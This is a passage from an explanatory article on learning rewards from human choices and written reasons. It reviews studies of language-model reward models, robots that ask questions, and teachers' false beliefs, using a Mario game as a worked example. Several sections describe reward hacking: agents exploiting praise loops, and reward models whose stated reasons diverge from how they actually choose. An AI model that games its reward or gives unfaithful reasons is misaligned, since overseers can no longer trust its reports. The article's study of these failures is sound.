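| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices gave better results than choices alone, and the annotators noticed the difference. But regularisation without reasons did at least as well, and adding reasons to it gave mixed results. At a weight of 0.2, adding reasons lowered the success rate from 81.7 to 73.3 per cent but slightly improved the robot's path length and clearance from obstacles. Much of the apparent benefit of reasons may therefore come from making the reward steadier, which a designer can do without asking the teacher anything more. The study also didn't include a misleading feature like the cubes' colour, where reasons should be most useful.

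### Written reasons for language models

Developers of language models use preference learning for qualities that a program can't easily check, such as whether an answer is helpful. A person compares two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict which one the person chooses. According to *R-Align* (2026), these reward models may rely too much on length or formatting.

Many newer reward models write out their reasoning before choosing. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that training a model to do this improved its judgements, and that it beat much larger models by up to 4.9 per cent. But the model produces this reasoning itself, so it may differ from the reasons people had for their choices.

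Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared models' reasons for preferring an answer with those of human experts. In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second answer, partly because the first exceeded the limit and never mentioned the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini made the same choice but cited the second answer's emoji and clear labels, and gave none of the experts' four reasons. The larger model o3 gave three of them. The best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40 per cent of the human reasons.

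The researchers then trained reward models on reasons that experts had written alongside their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and another language model checked which of these the reward model had found. The training reward was

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{choice}}$$

where R_choice is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. R_reasons is higher when the reward model finds more of the experts' points and lists them early. If the experts gave two reasons and the model's first and third points match them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83. If its second and third points match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.58.

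With otherwise identical training, the average score on two tests of judgement rose from 76.8 to 82.9 per cent for a smaller model and from 80.3 to 84.6 per cent for a larger one. The researchers also used the larger model to train another language model, which scored 69 per cent on creative writing, compared with 62 per cent when the reward model was trained on choices alone. On difficult general requests, the score rose only from 19 to 21 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

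Training on choices alone made the models' reasons worse. The share of one-sided reasons, which praise one answer without comparing it to the other, rose from 18 to 62 per cent. It fell to almost zero when training included the experts' reasons. Training only for correct choices evidently did little to encourage continued checking of the details.

Reasons did not always help. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons but not the choice, the model began to make choices that contradicted its reasoning. The larger model didn't improve on safety questions or on either set of mathematics questions. Its agreement with human reasons rose from 25 to 37 per cent on the kind of data it had trained on, but only from 24 to 25 per cent on creative writing judged by different people. A reward model may therefore learn the reasons one group of experts tends to give without learning to find the right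 reasons elsewhere.

Written reasons are also expensive to collect, as *GRAM-R²* (2025) points out. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this cost by training without human reasons. They also object to judging a model's reason by whether it agrees with a person's, because a model can give a good reason the person didn't think of, or repeat the person's reason while getting the supporting facts wrong.

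The DeCert method gives each explanation three scores, for whether its claims about the two answers are true, whether they cover the important differences, and whether they are enough to support the choice. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, so one bad score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43. DeCert then trains the reward model to prefer right choices to wrong ones, and to prefer better explanations to worse ones when both lead to the right choice.

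Sun and colleagues compared this with training on choices alone. Accuracy on one test rose from 63.3 to 67.0 per cent for a Llama model and from 73.5 to 76.2 per cent for a Qwen model. Both models also improved overall on a second test, but the Llama model did slightly worse on that test's reasoning and mathematics questions. Language models also did much of the scoring, so DeCert can inherit their errors in judging what matters.

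DeCert still needs people's choices. Its checks suit questions where the facts in the two answers determine which is better, so they would be less useful for a Mario teacher with unusual priorities. A program can check that Mario lost a life in one run and took longer in the other, but only the teacher knows which mattered more.

Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point, then checked whether the explanation changed accordingly. For the Llama model, it did in 88.9 per cent of cases after training with DeCert, up from 64.5 per cent. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish how the model makes its choice. For example, a reward model could write "because Mario did not lose a life", update the sentence correctly whenever he does lose one, and still choose between runs by counting his jumps.

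## When the words misstate what the teacher wants: tests and questions

A program can use a sincere reason exactly as the teacher gave it and still learn the wrong reward. The teacher may be mistaken about how the game works, leave out something that seems obvious, choose words to get a lesson across, or not know why they preferred one run to another. These problems start with the teacher, unlike the bonus for jumping, where the program treated a means as an end.

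### Teachers who are wrong about the world

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that skips the living room because it slips and can get stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating, but would approve if they knew. A program that trusts the rating may learn to send the robot into the living room, where it can get stuck.

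Gong and Zhang's program estimates what the owner wants and what the owner believes about the robot at the same time. It assumes that people picture the best behaviour for the robot, given their beliefs, and rate what they see by how closely it matches:

$$\text{rating} = g_{\max}\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

Here g_max is the highest possible rating, and p₁ is the probability of the robot's first action under the behaviour the person has in mind. If the highest rating is 10 and the robot takes two actions whose probabilities under that behaviour are 0.9 and 0.4, the rating is 10 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 6. The program searches for the combination of reward and beliefs that best explains all the ratings.

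In one test, simulated people watched a robot on a 7-by-7 grid and wrongly believed that its "up" and "down" commands were swapped. A person with this belief who wants the robot to go up will give high ratings to "down" commands. A program that assumes the person understands the commands will conclude that they want the robot at the bottom. Gong and Zhang report that when a program ignores false beliefs, the preferences it learns can be the complete opposite of the true ones. Their method recovered the true preferences better, both in simulation and in a study with people who misjudged a robot because of its appearance.

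Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether people's beliefs change their feedback, which earlier work had mostly assumed. In a randomised trial, 211 people helped plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Everyone had the same goal, but some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. The participants chose between routes, corrected routes by dragging them, and placed obstacles to stop the elf and make her replan. The message changed how dangerous they thought the edges were, and this changed all three kinds of feedback. Nearly all the participants came from one university, and they never saw the elf move, so they had less chance to notice a mistaken belief than a teacher who watches Mario play.

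A stated reason makes such mistakes easier to contain. Suppose a Mario teacher wrongly believes that jumping on enemies is deadly and says, "Do not jump on the enemy, or you will lose a life." In the small game that ends when Mario dies, a penalty of 8 for jumping reduces the value of jumping from 9 to 1. Walking is worth 2, so Mario walks into the enemy and usually dies. If the program instead attaches the penalty to losing a life, jumping is worth 9 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2 and walking is worth 2 − 0.8 × 8 = −4.4. Mario learns to jump, against the teacher's advice, and survives more often. This works because the teacher was right that losing a life is bad, and the agent could learn the true effect of jumping from experience.

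A teacher's false beliefs can still distort the size of the penalty inferred from their advice. Mario survives the hard enemy 40 per cent of the time, so advice to retreat implies a penalty above 6.7 if the teacher knows the odds. If the teacher thinks he survives only 20 per cent of the time, the same advice implies only a penalty above 10 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.5. A program that asks about trade-offs should therefore tell the teacher the odds.

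Some false beliefs matter less. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated some demonstrators who underestimated how often the agent would move in an unintended direction, and others who cared too little about later rewards. The error in the learned reward depended strongly on how much these misconceptions changed the demonstrators' behaviour. A teacher who thinks walking into an enemy always kills Mario, when it does so only 80 per cent of the time, will probably give the same advice as one who knows the true figure.

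A teacher's false belief can show up as a mismatch between the teacher's reasons and the agent's record, for example if the teacher calls an action deadly but Mario rarely dies after it. The simplest remedy, where possible, is to explain the game to the teacher. A short message was enough to change people's beliefs in the elf study, and one might also have prevented the tips about secret levels in the Mario study, whose version of the game had no such levels.

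If the teacher isn't available, a program can try to infer their beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a method that learns how a person thinks the world works from their actions in tasks whose goal the program knows. The program can then account for these beliefs when it infers an unknown reward. For example, a Mario player who keeps jumping too early for a coin may be misjudging the jump, and the program could allow for this when the same player demonstrates how to deal with enemies. In the paper's simulation, the method inferred accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, while a standard method failed.

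### Reasons that leave out the obvious

People who teach a task with several requirements tend to concentrate on some of them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person guiding a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but the distance to a nearby laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to pay attention to it.

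Merker and colleagues give each feature two numbers: a weight θ (theta), for how much the person cares about it, and a level of attention β, for how reliably their demonstrations reflect it. The probability of a demonstration depends on

$$\beta_1\theta_1\phi_1 + \beta_2\theta_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

where φ₁ is how much of feature 1 the demonstration contains. Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, demonstrations can't separate them. A weight of −5 with an attention level of 0.1 gives −0.5, and so does a weight of −0.5 with full attention. If attention is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about the weight at all.

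Something similar probably happens when people give reasons and never mention the flag because it seems too obvious. Keeping the environment reward makes up for that omission. If the teacher keeps leaving out features that the environment reward doesn't cover, collecting more reasons won't help, so the program has to ask.

### Praise and blame as messages

A teacher may also intend their words to guide the agent's next step, without considering how a program would add them up. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied this by asking people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden. The yard was a three-by-three grid, with the start at the bottom left, the house at the top right and four garden tiles at the bottom right. Each of 39 participants watched 24 dogs make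 one move each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to treats (+1).

Suppose a teacher praises each correct step (+0.5), including a step out of the garden, and scolds each step onto a garden tile (−0.5). A dog can walk up twice and right along the path, down twice through the garden, and left to the start. This loop earns four praises and two scoldings, a total of +1. A dog that wanted only to maximise its feedback would repeat the loop forever and never enter the house.

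On that route, the participants' feedback added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 created at least one loop that a reward-maximising dog would exploit. They seem to have considered how the dog would weigh praise against scolding, because 35 of them said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. Apparently they used praise to mean "that was right" and expected the dog to understand.

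The result didn't depend on how the scale mixed physical treatment with words. When another 80 people taught the same task, 36 of 40 created such a loop with shocks, taps, rubs and treats, and 35 of 40 did with scolding and praise alone. One large group rewarded correct moves, and another rewarded dogs for being on the path at all, even when they were walking away from the house, which makes an even easier loop.

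*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had already reported the first of these experiments, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. The 2015 paper also describes 37 people who trained a single dog over eight simulated days. On the last day, 24 of them still gave feedback that gave the loop a net positive reward. The rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog improved, although the goal stayed the same. Shrinking rewards are a useful sign to look for, because if a teacher praises the same jump less each day, the praise can't be a direct measure of how much the jump is worth.

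A program can avoid this problem by treating feedback as evidence about the right behaviour, much as Colas and colleagues' agent treated players' written advice. A second "Good!" for the same jump then raises the program's confidence that the jump was right but doesn't give Mario another point to collect. The same approach suits reasons, because a reason is more obviously a message than a treat is.

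Harsh words may be a poor guide to the size of a penalty. A teacher who shouts "No!" when Mario dies may be trying to get the agent's attention. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

Should a program then assume that its teacher is exaggerating and correct for it? *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two kinds of people. A literal human simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic human acts so as to teach the goal to a robot that expects a literal human. A robot can make either assumption about the person, and either may be wrong. The paper proves that it is worse to treat a literal human as pedagogic than the reverse. If U is the score that the human and robot achieve together, the argument comes down to two comparisons:

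$$U(\text{pedagogic human, literal robot}) \ge U(\text{literal human, literal robot}) \ge U(\text{literal human, pedagogic robot})$$

The first holds because the pedagogic human chooses whatever gets the best result from a literal robot. The second holds because the literal robot's assumption about the literal human is correct.

This favours taking a teacher's statements at face value when there is no evidence of exaggeration. It doesn't justify adding up praise as reward, because even the literal robot infers a goal from what the person does. The pedagogic assumption isn't always wrong, either. Sumers and colleagues built a pragmatic learner that assumed teachers choose what to mention, and it earned more with real teachers than their literal learner did.

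### Teachers who do not know why they chose

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report the causes of their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, object that the shoppers may have examined the pairs in order and judged the last one best. In that case their reason was true, but it left out what had influenced the judgement.

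In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people looked at two photographs, pointed to the face they found more attractive, and then explained their choice while looking at what was supposed to be the chosen photograph. In some trials, the experimenter had secretly switched the photographs. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. In the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning details that only the rejected face had.

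More careful questions can help. *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (Petitmengin and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment with an interviewer who guided some participants through describing how they had made their choice. These participants noticed 80 per cent of the switches.

The choices in these experiments mattered little, and the options were similar or even identical. A teacher who prefers the run where Mario survives to the one where he dies probably does know why. Teachers are more likely to misstate their reasons when two runs are nearly equally good, since they may choose on a vague impression and then name lives or coins because a reason seems to be required. Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe with reasons generated by a program, so their results can't show how much such mistakes affect a reward model.

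Reasons that misstate what the teacher wants fail to predict the teacher's later choices. If a teacher says they chose between two runs based on lives lost, the program can show two more runs that differ only in whether Mario loses a life, and then two that differ only in something else, such as speed. If the teacher has no preference in the first pair but a strong one in the second, they were probably judging speed. Until the program has checked, it should give more weight to the choice than to the reason.

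### Testing the learned reward

The most informative test puts the agent in a situation where the recommended action doesn't lead to the outcome the teacher named. Shaheen and colleagues used this principle to build the maps for their elf, calculating the best routes for stable and for slippery ground and then making maps on which the two routes shared their first three steps but diverged widely afterwards. A designer can likewise work out the best route under each reading of a teacher's reason and build maps on which those routes diverge.

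The table applies this to the small game, with the environment reward of 10 for the flag, a penalty of 5 for losing a life, or a bonus of 2 for killing an enemy.

| Situation | Lives matter | Killing enemies matters | Only the flag matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe path round the enemy takes one step longer | Goes round | Jumps | Goes round |
| A low ceiling prevents jumping | Stands still | Walks | Walks |

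The two situations together distinguish all three readings, though neither is enough alone. The designer can watch what the agent does in each and ask the teacher whether that behavior is right.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) uses new layouts in a similar way. Its simulated demonstrators moved around a grid, and the researchers changed the positions of the walls but not the rewards. They measured how often the learned model predicted the demonstrator's actions on the new grids, and how much true reward an agent could earn by planning with the learned reward. The second measure is often fairer because, when several actions are equally good, predicting the wrong one does no harm. But it requires knowing the true reward, which nobody does when the teacher is human.

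The next test therefore compares the program's ranking of runs with the teacher's own. Suppose the program gives 2 points per jump in the game with returning enemies. Without discounting, a run with ten jumps that never reaches the flag scores 20. Jumping once and reaching the flag scores 12, and going round to the flag scores 10. A teacher who wants Mario to survive and finish would rank the ten jumps last, but the program ranks them first, so three short recordings are enough to expose the problem.

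The designer should include the runs that the learned reward ranks highest, because the agent will try to imitate them. The designer should also include some runs that are plainly bad. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, used simulated runs with their participants partly because a real robot needs a safety filter, which would remove the bad behaviour. They cite evidence that a reward model trained only on acceptable behaviour gives too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

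Hiding and looping are often easy to see in a recording, but a program can also search for them before training starts. In the dog study, Ho and colleagues calculated the best policy for each participant's feedback, followed it, and checked whether the dog returned to a tile it had visited. With a discount factor of 0.99, the dog returned to one for 38 of the 39 participants. In Mario, a return isn't always a fault, since he may have to go back. Repeated returns that each earn reward are worth checking, as are long waits in a safe place.

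Finally, the designer can train a second agent without the added reward and compare the two. If they behave alike, the environment reward probably covered the outcome already. If the agent with the added reward jumps more but dies just as often, the program has probably rewarded the action rather than the outcome. In the level with easy and hard enemies, adding a penalty of 10 for dying cuts deaths from 35 to 5 per 100 encounters, but it also cuts the number of times Mario reaches the flag from 65 to 45. The designer can ask the teacher whether 30 fewer deaths are worth reaching the flag 20 fewer times.

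### What one question can settle

When two readings remain possible, a well-chosen question can provide much of the information that these tests would. Suppose a teacher says "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life," and a program gives a 50 per cent probability to each of two readings, that the teacher cares about lives or that the teacher cares about killing enemies. The program shows the teacher two runs that Mario survives, one in which he avoids the enemy and another in which he jumps on it.

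If lives matter, the program expects the teacher to choose avoidance 80 per cent of the time. If killing enemies matters, it expects this 10 per cent of the time. The teacher chooses avoidance, and the probability that lives matter becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.40}{0.45} \approx 0.89$$

A second answer of the same kind, on a different pair of runs, would raise the probability to 98 per cent. If the teacher had chosen the jump the first time, the probability would have fallen to 0.10/0.55, or about 18 per cent.

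By contrast, asking the teacher to compare a run in which Mario jumps on the enemy with one in which the enemy kills him would be a poor question. Both readings predict that the teacher will prefer the jump, so the answer would do almost nothing to show the program which reading is right. A program can compare questions by their expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer reduces its uncertainty. Two equally likely readings amount to one bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss. The question about avoidance removes about 0.4 bits on average.

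How much the program learns from the answer depends on its assumptions about the teacher. Suppose a teacher who likes killing enemies also believes that jumping is dangerous, and so chooses avoidance 40 per cent of the time. The same answer then raises the probability that the teacher cares about lives to only 67 per cent. The calculation also leaves out readings that nobody thought of, so if the teacher chose avoidance because it looked faster, the program would become more confident in a wrong reading.

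### Two robots that ask

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues built a robot that works out which features to ask a person about. It looks at how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations. If the person always keeps the cup upright, they were probably paying attention to its angle, while widely varying distances to the laptop suggest they weren't paying attention to that distance. Simulated demonstrations show how much variation to expect when a person is or isn't paying attention to a feature. A language model first removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the remaining features, for example by telling the person it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

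In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person took part in three conditions, with three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot either asked for demonstrations without giving guidance, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature. The table gives the change in the quality of the learned reward and the participants' workload on a standard questionnaire. For reward quality, 1 is the full range of true reward across the test runs.

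| Condition | Change in quality | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| Robot shows its behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 |

Only naming the feature improved the reward, by about 2 per cent of the range. In this third condition, the program weighted the new demonstrations on the assumption that people had concentrated on the named feature. Without this weighting, the gain disappeared (the change was −0.017). When the program applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

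The question still changed what people did. Those who heard the feature named usually reported concentrating on it, while those who only watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn. The differences in workload could easily be due to chance. Five people preferred hearing the feature named, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. The researchers had told everyone what the robot should take into account and made sure it always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot asks about the wrong feature.

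Reasons that a teacher volunteers could help with this weighting. A teacher who demonstrates a jump and adds "so you do not lose a life" has already told the program what they were attending to, so the program might be able to weight that demonstration correctly without asking.

Their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two runs. The program keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated well, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then selects the pair of runs with the highest expected information gain, which usually differs in the neglected features. In simulation, this beat standard preference learning by 13 per cent after five questions and by 11 per cent after ten.

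Another 12 people answered standard and targeted questions, each with and without an explanation that named the neglected feature. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Targeted questions and explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more than their separate effects would suggest. With the explanation, people also found the questions easier to understand and answer, and their workload fell. But they didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and the group had no clear favorite among the four versions.

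Again, the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, the program sometimes listed a well-demonstrated feature by mistake, which made it discard a good estimate and need several answers to recover it.

In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as the questions continued. The simulated people considered only the named feature, so their answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. One real participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature. In Mario, a program that asked only about lives would become certain that they matter without learning how many flags a life is worth. After the first few questions, the program should ask about trade-offs.

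### The price of a question

Asking questions takes the teacher's time and attention. Merker and colleagues compared the workload of people who answered preference questions with that of people who gave extra demonstrations in the earlier study, looking only at conditions that named the feature. The overall scores were 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, but with 12 people in each group the difference wasn't significant. Physical demand was clearly lower for questions, at 3.8 compared with 31.7, because choosing a run doesn't require moving a robot arm. Without the physical part, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7, so answering questions may be no less mentally tiring than giving demonstrations.

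As with the uncertain penalty for dying, a question is worth this effort only if the answer could change what the agent does. In the game with a safe path round the enemy, using the penalty of 5 and the bonus of 2 from the table of readings, going round is worth about 9.0 under either reading. Jumping is worth about 8.1 if lives matter and 10.6 if killing enemies matters, an average of 9.3, so Mario should jump if he doesn't ask. If he first asks the question about avoidance, he goes round if the teacher chooses avoidance and jumps otherwise, which is worth about 9.6 on average.

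The question is therefore worth about 0.3 for a single enemy, which may be too little to justify interrupting the teacher. But Mario can reuse the answer whenever he faces the same choice, and over 100 encounters it is worth about 30. It makes sense to ask early, and about outcomes that will come up again.

If the teacher isn't there or the agent has to act at once, the agent can choose an action that is acceptable under every reading it still considers likely. In the example, that means going round the enemy. Mario gets about 0.3 less reward on average than he would by jumping, but he avoids a needless risk if lives do matter.

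The case for caution is stronger when a mistake can't be undone. A robot that isn't sure whether its owner minds coffee near the laptop can take a slightly longer route and ask afterwards, because losing a few seconds is much less serious than ruining the laptop.

Caution works badly when every useful action looks wrong under some reading of the teacher's words. Under the low ceiling, walking is the best choice if only the flag matters, but a mistake if lives matter too. A cautious agent would stand still as long as it was uncertain, and it would receive no penalty under either reading to correct this. If Mario is going to wait anyway, the program loses nothing by asking the teacher in the meantime.
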